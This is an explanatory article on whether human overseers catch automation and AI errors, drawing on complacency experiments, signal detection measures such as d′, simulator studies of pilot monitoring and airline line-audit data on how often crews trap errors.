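# Whether human overseers catch AI errors, and whether physiological measures can check that they do

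## What it means for an overseer to catch an error

Human oversight of automation means having a person, the overseer, watch a machine at work and step in when it goes wrong. Airline crews watch autopilots, radiologists review scans that software has already read, and programmers check code that an AI agent wrote. Oversight only helps if the overseer notices the machine's errors. For decades, researchers have studied how often overseers do, first in aircraft, power plants and factories, and later with AI systems. Some now also use eye trackers, heart-rate monitors, and scalp electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to try to check whether an overseer has noticed an error.

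*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it (the EU's AI Act, for example, requires such oversight of high-risk systems). "Deliberate" means that somebody has been given the job and trained for it, so a user who happens to spot a mistake is not performing oversight under this definition.

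Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right goal, but a poor measure of the overseer's performance. An overseer may notice every error and prevent no harm because they lack the authority to stop the system. Another may doze through a month in which the system happens not to fail. Assessing the overseer therefore requires looking at the steps between the overseer's monitoring and the outcome.

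### From error to correction

Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that searches head CT scans for bleeding. Five things have to happen for a radiologist to correct one of its errors.

1. The error occurs: the software rates a scan as clear although the patient is bleeding.
2. Evidence of the error is available: the blood shows on the images, and the radiologist has access to them.
3. The radiologist looks at the evidence, which means opening the right images and not only the software's score.
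4. The radiologist recognises the error: that patch is blood, so the software is wrong.
5. The radiologist acts and changes the report.

Catching an error is step four, and correcting it is step five. An overseer who catches an error may still fail to correct it because they lack the authority, skill or willingness to intervene, or because no workable intervention exists by then. In aviation, a crew that both catches and corrects an error is said to have "trapped" it.

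A miss is any case in which an error was present and the overseer did not recognise it, whatever the reason. Gaube and colleagues list the usual causes. Systems can hide the relevant cues, deliver them late or scatter them over several screens. A cluttered display, too little time or weak training can keep a person from noticing a cue that is there. A person can also see the cue but misread it, because of what they already believe or because a false alarm would have serious consequences. Each cause needs its own remedy. A better display, for example, would not help a radiologist who saw blood on a scan but took it for an artefact. A count of misses does not show which remedy is needed.

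Silent defects are errors in an AI system's work that no test, alarm or message reveals. Evidence of them exists, usually in the output itself, but the overseer has to look for it without being prompted.

### The automated cockpit

Much of the measurement comes from airline flight decks, where two pilots share the work. Under guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (*Flightpath Management*, 2022), one pilot at a time, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or through the automatic systems. The other, the pilot monitoring, watches, cross-checks and stands ready to intervene. Airlines used to call this role "pilot not flying", but many changed the name because it described only what that pilot was not doing. The main automatic systems are the autopilot, which steers, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and the flight management system, a computer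 that holds the planned route.

The autopilot has different modes for holding a compass heading, descending at a fixed rate, and following the stored route with its altitude limits. Small labels on the main display, called mode annunciations, show which modes are active. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, describes these labels as the crew's source for "who is doing what" and complains that manufacturers have built in a very large number of modes and sub-modes.

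Even a simple turn requires many checks. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) describes how pilots change heading with the autopilot on. The pilot monitoring reads the controller's instruction back over the radio, and both pilots acknowledge it. The pilot flying turns a knob to the new heading, and both check that the marker on the display has moved to the right place. The pilot flying selects the heading mode, and both check the mode annunciation. The autopilot banks the aircraft, and both check the instruments to confirm the turn.

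The same guide reprints an incident from March 2013 that shows the chain breaking. The crew of an Airbus A321 was descending along a route with altitude limits. The captain adjusted the descent by hand, re-engaged the automatic profile, and both pilots believed that the aircraft would now respect the limits. In fact it had dropped out of that mode into "vertical speed", which holds a rate of descent and takes no account of them. The annunciation was on the display. The pilots were deep in a discussion, and they passed a point at 14,000 feet that they should have crossed between 15,000 and 16,000. The evidence was available, then, and the break came at looking or at recognising. (The autopilot may well have worked exactly as its designers intended. For an overseer, a machine errs when it departs from what the people in charge want it to do.)

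In a second incident, in July 2013, the captain of an Airbus A320 did watch as the first officer entered new takeoff data and mistakenly changed a correct flap setting of 3 to 1. The captain later wrote that he had watched "thinking that I was verifying it at the same time". When he queried the setting during the checklist, the first officer glanced at the data and confirmed the wrong number. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide distinguishes looking *for* something from looking *at* it. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) goes further, describing monitoring as sense-making rather than scanning. A pilot who has no clear expectation of what the display should show can read it correctly and still not notice an error.

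### Three meanings of "error detection"

The two incidents also help to separate three events that all go by the name of error detection.

The A321 crew failed to notice the autopilot's error. It was flying in a way they did not intend, and to catch that they had to compare its behaviour with the plan.

The A320's first officer would have noticed his own error if he had felt, as his finger left the key, that he had pressed the wrong one. Most people know this feeling from typing.

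A sensor detecting that the operator has made an error is another separate case. A hypothetical program could flag, from the first officer's heart rate or EEG alone, that he has just made a mistake. He would not need to be aware of the mistake, and the program would be most useful when he wasn't.

Most physiological research concerns people noticing their own slips, or sensors that flag an operator's error. Oversight of AI depends on people noticing the machine's errors, and there are reasons to doubt that the results apply there. Someone who presses a wrong key can compare the outcome with an intention and a movement, and the computer logs when the key was pressed. An overseer reading an AI system's report has made no such movement. The overseer may notice an error three minutes into the reading, or never, so researchers don't know when to look for a physiological response.

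### Hits, false alarms and d′

Measuring how well an overseer catches errors requires cases where the right answer is known. A common way to get them is to plant errors by deliberately putting known mistakes into the system's output. Every judgment then falls into one of four classes. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection (the overseer rejects the suspicion of an error, not the output).

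Suppose an overseer reviews 400 outputs, of which 40 contain planted errors and 360 are sound.

| | 40 flawed outputs | 360 sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags it | 24 hits | 18 false alarms |
| Overseer passes it | 16 misses | 342 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 24/40, or 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is 18/360, or 0.05. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for yes-or-no judgments made on uncertain evidence, combines the two into a discriminability index:

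d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 is at zero, 0.60 is at about 0.25, and 0.05 is at about −1.64. So d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9.

The formula assumes that each output gives the overseer a weak or strong impression that something is wrong. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for sound outputs and another, centred higher, for flawed ones. In the simplest form of the theory, both curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks is d′. The overseer flags an output when the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models in the overseer's role, points out that a model's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling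 bad work from good or only because it has become readier to flag outputs.

A hit rate on its own mixes the two up. Compare four imaginary overseers of the same 400 outputs:

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of all judgments correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.60 | 0.05 | 91.5% | 1.9 |
| Same eye, more suspicious | 0.80 | 0.14 | 85% | 1.9 |
| Flags 60% of outputs at random | 0.60 | 0.60 | 42% | 0 |
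| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | cannot be computed |

The random flagger has the same hit rate as the first overseer but cannot tell good work from bad. The suspicious overseer catches eight more errors than the first but is no better at telling them apart from sound work, and raises 34 more false alarms, so someone must re-examine 34 more pieces of sound work. That may be worthwhile where a missed error is dangerous, but a manager would be wrong to take the higher hit rate as a sign of greater skill. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because nine in ten outputs are sound and an overseer who passes everything therefore scores 90%.

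Researchers began applying signal detection theory to AI oversight fairly recently. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used it to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring in signal detection terms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to argue that people can perform equally well with two kinds of AI assistance even though each kind pushes their errors in a different direction. The word "sensitivity" causes confusion in this literature because signal detection researchers often use it for d′, while in medicine and machine learning it means the hit rate.

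An overseer who catches every planted error has a hit rate of 1, and z of 1 is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when scoring how well people told AI teammates from human ones. In the worked example, the correction barely changes d′, which stays at about 1.9. But with only five planted errors, it lowers a perfect hit rate to 5.5/6, or 0.92, and the result no longer distinguishes an excellent overseer from a lucky one.

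These numbers are harder to get in a cockpit. AI outputs come one at a time and can be counted, but a descent is continuous, so nobody can say how many correct rejections a pilot made. Flight studies therefore tend to report the share of errors that crews caught but not a false-alarm rate.

### What can count as evidence of a catch

Scoring a hit is also not quite the same as catching an error. An overseer who flags a flawed output for a bad reason scores a hit without having recognised the error. A pilot who sees a deviation and keeps quiet has caught the error but is scored as a miss. This problem is serious enough that the Flight Safety Foundation's guide has a recommendation about it. Recognition happens inside a person, so researchers have to infer it, and they have three kinds of evidence for doing so.

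The easiest method is self-report, in which overseers say what they noticed, how thoroughly they checked, and how confident they are. But people often don't know when their own monitoring has lapsed. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes this to missing feedback. The aircraft nearly always levels off at the altitude the crew set, whether or not anyone was watching, so a lapse usually has no consequence that would alert the pilot to it. By contrast, a pilot who botches a landing flare feels it at once.

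Behaviour is what the overseer visibly does, such as calling out a deviation, running a test, rejecting an output or spending longer on it. Gaze mostly counts as behaviour, even though recording it takes a sensor, because an eye tracker shows where a person looked, which is evidence about step three of the chain. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, distinguishes this kind of "behavioural" oversight from "perceived" oversight, which is the person's own rating, and from "effective" oversight. Effective oversight goes beyond catching an error because the person must also fix the defect they found.

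Physiological measures (heart rate, breathing, pupil size and brain activity) are appealing because they might register recognition itself, even in the pilot who keeps quiet, and do not depend on the overseer's word. But they are hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that the same bodily response can accompany different mental processes depending on the task and the moment. If an overseer's heart speeds up while a flawed output is on the screen, they may have spotted the flaw, but they may also be struggling with a hard paragraph or have remembered that they are late for a meeting.

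## Why people watching reliable automation miss its failures

When a machine almost always works, the people watching it tend to check it less. People in aviation call this complacency, and NASA's incident-reporting system used the word as a category by the 1970s, as Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Here it means checking a reliable automated system less than its failures warrant. Incident reports are poor evidence of complacency, because an investigator who already knows a crew missed something can easily conclude they were complacent. To get better evidence, researchers have to make a machine fail on purpose and count how many people notice.

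### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation. Over four 30-minute sessions, each participant manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold them at a set level. Meanwhile, software watched gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

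The 1992 report describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from its normal position. If the software detected the shift, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only the pointer showed that anything was wrong. The participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

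Half the participants had software of constant reliability. For some of them, it detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), leaving two for the person to find. For the others, it detected 9 (about 56%). The remaining participants had software that alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to be more dangerous, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

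During practice, when people did all three jobs by hand, both groups caught gauge faults at similar, high rates. Once the software took over the gauges, the group with variable reliability was catching more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. Constant reliability also led to substantially worse detection in the 1993 experiment, after about 20 minutes.

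When the software's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference. People who had seven failures to find in each block did no better than people who had two, and they did worse than the variable group, which had four and a half to find on average. At these levels, then, the scarcity of failures can't explain the misses, and whether reliability varies seems to matter more.

In their second 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected failures very efficiently at every level of automation reliability. So the faults were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks and the software seemed to be handling the gauges.

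### When failures are rare

One objection is that no airline would accept an autopilot as unreliable as this software, since even the better version failed twice every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that complacency would still be a problem at 99% reliability or above, but they had not tested it.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor automation that failed once in a 30-minute session. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on a simple monitoring task and on a complex one done alongside other tasks. When people did the complex task on its own, they caught the failure equally well early and late.

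Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and also tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Detection was worse on more mentally demanding displays, and it declined as people gained experience with the system. This decline counts against the hope that experienced overseers will do better than the novices in most of these experiments.

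In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising software that searched three video-style feeds. The software made two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. The first error was caught by 34% of participants and the second by 67%.

Participants who didn't detect the failures came to trust the software more, and those who did came to trust it less. This makes sense because an unnoticed failure looks like a success. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) also reports the common finding that people who trust a system more monitor it worse. Trust may make people check less, but checking less also keeps them from seeing the failures that would have reduced their trust.

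### Errors that leave nothing to look at

The gap between 34% and 67% is consistent with an earlier experiment. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people supervise three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The software could err by overlooking something (an automation miss) or by reporting something that wasn't there (an automation false alarm). Participants failed to catch automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms.

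This is likely because a false alarm gives the overseer something on the screen to check, whereas an automation miss, like a silent defect, shows nothing, so the overseer has to search the raw material.

Participants also caught fewer failures when their workload was high. But a display's reliability made little difference to how often they caught its failures, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three displays. Foroughi and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust or distrust a system as a whole instead of judging each part. If so, people might trust a poor component too much when it is next to a very good one.

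False alarms and missed failures also change where people look. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an alarm meant to sound when a gauge showed a failure. One group's alarm was perfect, one erred mostly by giving false alarms, and one erred mostly by staying silent when it should have sounded. The researchers rated both imperfect alarms as 60% reliable and told each group what sort of alarm it had.

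| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges (low workload) | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| System failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| System failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time before the eyes reached the gauges (high workload) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

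The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the study had only 39 pilots in four groups and ten failures each, but busy pilots with an unreliable alarm did much worse than busy pilots with no alarm. Wickens and colleagues explain this by distinguishing reliance, which is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, from compliance, which is responding promptly when it sounds. When an alarm misses failures, pilots rely on it less, so they spend more time watching the gauges and less on their other work. When it gives false alarms, they comply less and respond to real failures late or not at all.

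### What causes the misses

Researchers have proposed several causes. They often occur together, and they call for different remedies.

The oldest explanation is a decline in vigilance. People who watch one thing for a long time get worse at spotting changes in it, and many researchers think this is because sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The single-failure experiment fits this explanation, since people did worse late in the session. But the explanation may apply less outside the laboratory, where overseers rarely watch one thing for long.

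Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and had them act as pilot monitoring. A standard duty of that role is to call out as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flight hours each on average, and they knew that an experimenter was sitting behind them. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made every callout. (A missed callout is a lapse in monitoring, not a failure to catch a machine's error, as nothing was necessarily wrong with the flight.)

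The pilots' performance did not decline over time. Their periods of watching averaged 16.5 minutes, which is long enough for most of the decline to appear in laboratory studies. Casner and Schooler think the pilots avoided this decline because other work kept interrupting them.

Those interruptions also caused misses. Pilots succeeded at 82% of callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but at 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. They didn't seem to arrange their other work around the callouts, perhaps because a call from air traffic control can't easily wait. Together with the gauge-only experiment and the drone study, these results make competing tasks the best supported of these causes.

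Removing the other tasks has a drawback, though, because pilots' minds wander more when they only have to monitor. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported off-task thoughts 10% of the time when they were busy with something else and 43% of the time when they had nothing to do but monitor. The monitoring role itself may also encourage off-task thoughts. With the highest level of automation in use, the same pilots reported them 41% of the time as pilot monitoring but 21% as pilot flying, even though both jobs then consisted largely of watching the automation.

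Pilots whose minds wandered missed more callouts on arrival routes but fewer on approaches. On arrival routes, where one altitude follows another without a break, pilots who reported off-task thoughts shortly after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, against 91% for pilots whose thoughts were on the flight. On approaches, which have gaps between instructions, the figures were 92% for pilots with off-task thoughts and 70% for the others. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps when there were any. The samples are small (the 92% is based on 13 callouts), and reports made before a callout did not predict whether pilots would make it, possibly because the question itself reminded them of their duty.

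Casner and Schooler then sorted the 35 missed callouts by cause. Other tasks alone accounted for nine, mind-wandering alone for eight, and both together for six. They attributed none to declining vigilance and could not explain the remaining twelve.

People also seem to daydream more when a task is going well. In an earlier simulator study by the same two researchers, *Thoughts in flight* (2014), 18 pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time when they were meeting their altitude and speed targets, and 7% when they were missing them. The level of automation made little difference to these rates. Pilots using more automation did think ahead about the flight more often, as designers hope.

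The evidence that people miss failures because they are rare is mixed. The 1992 experiment found no difference between two failures and seven in ten minutes, and the 2019 study found little difference between 70% and 95% reliability. But Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability increased, and Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran 120 non-pilots through a flight simulation, found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. Perhaps rarity matters mainly once failures are so infrequent that people no longer expect any. It could make people look less, or look as much as before but need stronger evidence before flagging an error.

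The last cause is a loss of understanding. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) discussed the usual practice of automating routine work and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then gets little practice and may have only a vague idea of what the process is doing when it goes wrong. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". *Thoughts in flight* cites experiments in which pilots using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation, or did not know where they were. Such a pilot may look straight at an instrument or mode display and see nothing wrong.

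If people lose track because they have stopped doing the work, giving some of it back should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, temporarily returned an automated task to people, either on a schedule or in response to their performance. Both methods improved monitoring. This doesn't prove that people had lacked understanding, because a spell of manual work might equally have made them more alert.

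### When checking less is sensible

All of this treats a missed failure as the overseer's fault. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when the real problem may be a badly designed system. More broadly, they argued that checking a reliable system only rarely may be rational, and that even an overseer who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. A miss therefore doesn't prove complacency unless researchers also have a standard for how much the overseer should have checked.

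A simple version of the standard compares the cost of a check with what it can be expected to save:

checking pays when error rate × cost of an undetected error > cost of a check

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious errors are as well as how often they occur. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds an error, and an undetected error takes an hour to fix. If 10% of outputs are wrong, 100 checks take 100 minutes and save 600. If 1% are wrong, the same checks save only 60 minutes, so the overseer would do better to skip them. But if each undetected error took 40 hours to fix, checking every output would be worthwhile in both cases.

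The drone pilots with the perfect alarm show that neglect can be sensible. They looked at the gauges less than half as much as the pilots with no alarm, and they detected every failure.

Bagheri and Jamieson worked out such a standard for the multi-task flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. By their calculation, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In the 1992 version of the task, a fault disappeared after ten seconds, so anyone who wanted to catch every fault had to look at least that often. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. However, these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

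The instructions in the 1992 experiment also support Moray and Inagaki's view. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so someone who neglected the gauges was partly doing as asked. But the variable group had the same instructions and caught far more failures without doing significantly worse on its other tasks. The constant group could evidently have caught more, whether or not it is fair to call it complacent.

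### Worse overseers, safer systems

Even when overseers really do get worse, the overall result can improve. Take two invented systems, each producing 1,000 outputs:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Errors the overseer catches | 70 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 6 |

The overseer of the newer system catches a much smaller share of its errors, but only a fifth as many errors get through as with the older system. Even if the overseer caught none, only ten would get through. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would wrongly conclude that the newer system was more dangerous.

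That comfort depends on the errors being equally serious and on people using both systems equally. If an organisation gives the newer system five times as much work because of its reputation, 30 errors get through again. Averages also hide periods when errors cluster. If the newer system broke down and produced 100 wrong outputs in a row, an overseer who still caught 40% would miss 60.

A real overseer would probably become more careful after the first few failures. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched the gauge software off without warning. The participants who had worked with constant reliability started catching more faults, but still caught fewer than the group who had worked with variable reliability.

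## How often airline crews catch errors

Researchers measure how often airline crews catch errors by sending a trained observer to sit in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. The observer records what goes wrong and whether anyone corrects it. Researchers rely on observation because nobody plants errors on real airline flights.

### Sixty flights from the jump seat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a NASA study of 60 scheduled flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, rode on all of them between 2005 and 2008. He tried to record every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small, and noted whether either pilot pointed it out, whether anyone corrected it and what came of it. The researchers use the word "deviation" because some were not errors. For example, a pilot may be right to skip a callout in order to listen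 to a controller.

Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. But crews have many chances to deviate. One airline's checklists had 197 items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman think crews probably deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so.

What worried them was how few deviations anyone trapped, or even discussed: 161 of the 899, or 18%.

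| Type of deviation | Number | Share trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures (controlling, navigating and configuring the aircraft, planning, communicating) | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring (callouts, cross-checks, watching the aircraft) | 391 | 6% |

The 6% is the share of monitoring failures that somebody corrected, not the share of errors that monitoring pilots caught. Over half of these failures were late or missing callouts, mostly the call that the aircraft has 1,000 feet to go before its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, which is not far from the 25% of altitude callouts that Casner and Schooler's pilots missed in a simulator. The 35% is the better guide to how well crews catch operating errors.

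Within each type, the rates varied widely. Crews or others trapped 14 of 18 wrong settings on the panel that controls the autopilot and 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems, but only 3 of 57 failures to plan for contingencies and 1 of 113 omissions of a required cross-check. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people trap the deviations with conspicuous consequences, such as a wrong heading, which soon turns the aircraft the wrong way. An omitted check has no such visible effect.

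The 18% includes deviations that the pilots did not catch themselves. The pilots caught 129, or 14%. Air traffic controllers caught 17, Berman 11, and flight attendants and the aircraft's systems two each. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a flight on which the first officer swapped the digits of an assigned heading while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain did not check the entry, and Berman spoke up because he feared a conflict with other traffic after take-off.

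Only one observer could ride on each flight, so nobody could check whether a second would have recorded the same things. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. He was sometimes too busy writing to see everything, and he found more checklist and procedure deviations in the aircraft he knew best.

### Why other studies report higher rates

Thirty-nine of the 60 flights were part of a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, in which an airline has observers ride on a sample of its normal flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, traces the method to 1994, when Delta Air Lines asked researchers at the University of Texas whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Two years later, at Continental Airlines, observers also began recording errors and how crews dealt with them.

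Pilots who fear punishment may fly more carefully than usual when observed. So observers record no names or flight numbers, crews can refuse to take part, and management and the pilots' union agree in writing that nobody will use the results for discipline. Even so, pilots know they are being watched, and the results may be somewhat better than on an unobserved flight. After the flights, a panel checks each recorded error against the airline's procedures.

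The audits have the advantage of covering uneventful flights. Flight-data recordings identify when an aircraft exceeded set limits, and voluntary reports cover the events that pilots choose to report, as the FAA points out in its guidance on the method. Neither would reveal a harmless error that nobody noticed.

Several audits found higher rates than Dismukes and Berman, who cite 36% of errors trapped in the early audits in *Threat and Error Management* (Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich, 1999) and 63% "detected and actively managed" in *Crew Familiarity* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2006). The largest count, in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006), draws on audits at 25 airlines. Crews there did not detect or did not respond to about 45% of errors, so they responded to about 55%. In the simulator study *Error Management Training* (Thomas, 2005), crews detected about half of their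 errors.

| Study | Setting | Errors or deviations recorded | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismukes and Berman | 60 normal flights | 15 per flight | Trapped or discussed | 18% |
| Klinect and colleagues, 1999 | 314 normal flights | 1.8 per flight | Trapped | 36% |
| Thomas | 40 simulator sessions | 7 per session | Detected by the crew | 50% |
| Merritt and Klinect | 4,532 normal flights | 3 per flight | Detected and responded to | about 55% |
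| Thomas and Petrilli | 154 normal flights | – | Detected and actively managed | 63% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how small a deviation observers record. Berman recorded about eight times as many per flight as the 1999 observers. More were trapped on his flights, about 2.7 per flight against 0.7, but they made up a smaller share of the total. Excluding omitted callouts and cross-checks would have raised the share trapped on the same flights from 18% to 26%. The share of flights with at least one error varies similarly: 64% in the 1999 audits, about 80% in Merritt and Klinect's, 94% in an airline's first audit described by the Flight Safety Foundation, and 100% in Berman's. Outside aviation, a Federal Railroad Administration (2024) study of errors in railway radio messages found that 95% went undetected.

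The studies also measure different things, and one that counts errors noticed can report a much higher rate for the same events than one that counts errors corrected. Thomas's observers recorded detection and response separately. Either the crew or the instructor noticed about 83% of errors in handling the aircraft, but crews dealt successfully with only 54%. The rest of the errors they noticed led to another error or left the aircraft in an unsafe state.

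Thomas and Petrilli describe the data behind the 63% as coming from normal flights at a commercial airline. Dismukes and Berman therefore seem mistaken in attributing the high figure to a simulator, where the pressures of a real flight are missing. The study that did use a simulator found a lower rate, although instructors pointed out another 19% of errors, some of which the crews might have caught on their own. Differences between airlines and in what the observers counted are likelier reasons for the high figure, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

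None of these flights took place after 2008. Airlines have run many audits since then, and by 2013 the organisation behind most of them had collected more than 20,000 observations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But airlines often keep the detailed results confidential. For example, *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007) describes an audit of 57 flights in Australia, but the full findings went into a confidential report. A newer programme, described in American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021), looks at what goes well on flights and why. So it is unclear whether today's crews would do better or worse than those of twenty years ago.

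### Noticing without speaking up

Dismukes and Berman say that, from the jump seat, they could not tell a pilot who had noticed a deviation and kept quiet from one who hadn't noticed. Their 18% is therefore the share of deviations that crews trapped, and the share that someone noticed must be at least as high and could be much higher.

The difference between captains and first officers suggests that some errors go uncorrected because the monitoring pilot notices them but doesn't speak up. Captains who were monitoring trapped 27.9% of the deviations that the first officer made while flying, while first officers who were monitoring trapped 12.1% of the captain's. Captains might notice more, but a first officer is also correcting a superior. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator experiments in which first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave commands. First officers were also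 less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain.

The experimenters asked pilots why they had let errors pass. The most common reason, among both captains and first officers, was that they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to need intervention. The second most common was that they had not noticed it. These answers are self-reports, and it is more comfortable to say "I saw it, but it didn't matter" than "I missed it". Still, they make it unlikely that every untrapped deviation went unnoticed.

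Pilots sometimes also have good reason to stay silent about an error. A captain who corrects every slip can discourage the first officer from speaking openly, and a first officer who does so can make the cockpit tense. But pilots can't always tell at the time which errors will be harmless.

Crews left other deviations uncorrected because they had chosen them. In the 1999 audits, deliberate departures from procedure made up 54% of all errors. Klinect told the Flight Safety Foundation that running a checklist from memory was "a classic" example, usually done to save time. Berman saw pilots do this 17 times, and nobody corrected it, though the pilots presumably noticed.

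Landing approaches are the clearest case of crews knowing about a problem and continuing anyway. An approach is "unstabilised" if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height. The crew is then supposed to abandon the approach and go around. In Merritt and Klinect's audits, crews did so on only 5% of unstabilised approaches. Merritt and Klinect write that the other crews continued even though they knew they were outside the limits. On Berman's flights, eight crews continued past the point where they should have gone around.

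The US National Transportation Safety Board found that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84% of major airline accidents it attributed to crew error over a 12-year period. According to Dismukes and Berman, the accident reports also lacked the information needed to tell whether pilots had failed to notice an error or had noticed it but not mentioned it.

### Mostly the crew's errors, not the machine's

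In these studies, an "error" is something the crew did or failed to do. Only 60 of the 899 deviations in Berman's study were mistakes in operating the automation, such as entering the wrong data or not arming a mode. Crews or others caught half of them. Catching a colleague's wrong entry is similar to catching a machine's error, because both require comparing what the aircraft is about to do with what it should do. But the pilot has help that the overseer of an AI system may lack, because the colleague is in the next seat and procedures often require them to announce the change.

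The audits count equipment faults, including automation faults, as "threats", along with bad weather and controllers' mistakes. Crews are much better at detecting threats. Thomas reports that they typically miss fewer than 10% of them on normal flights. In his simulator sessions they missed fewer than 1%, though pilots in a simulator expect things to go wrong.

The 90% figure does not measure how often pilots catch automation failures. A large share of the threats counted are hard to overlook, such as thunderstorms or awkward instructions from controllers. Observers can also record only the threats they notice, so an automation failure that both they and the pilots missed would not appear in the data.

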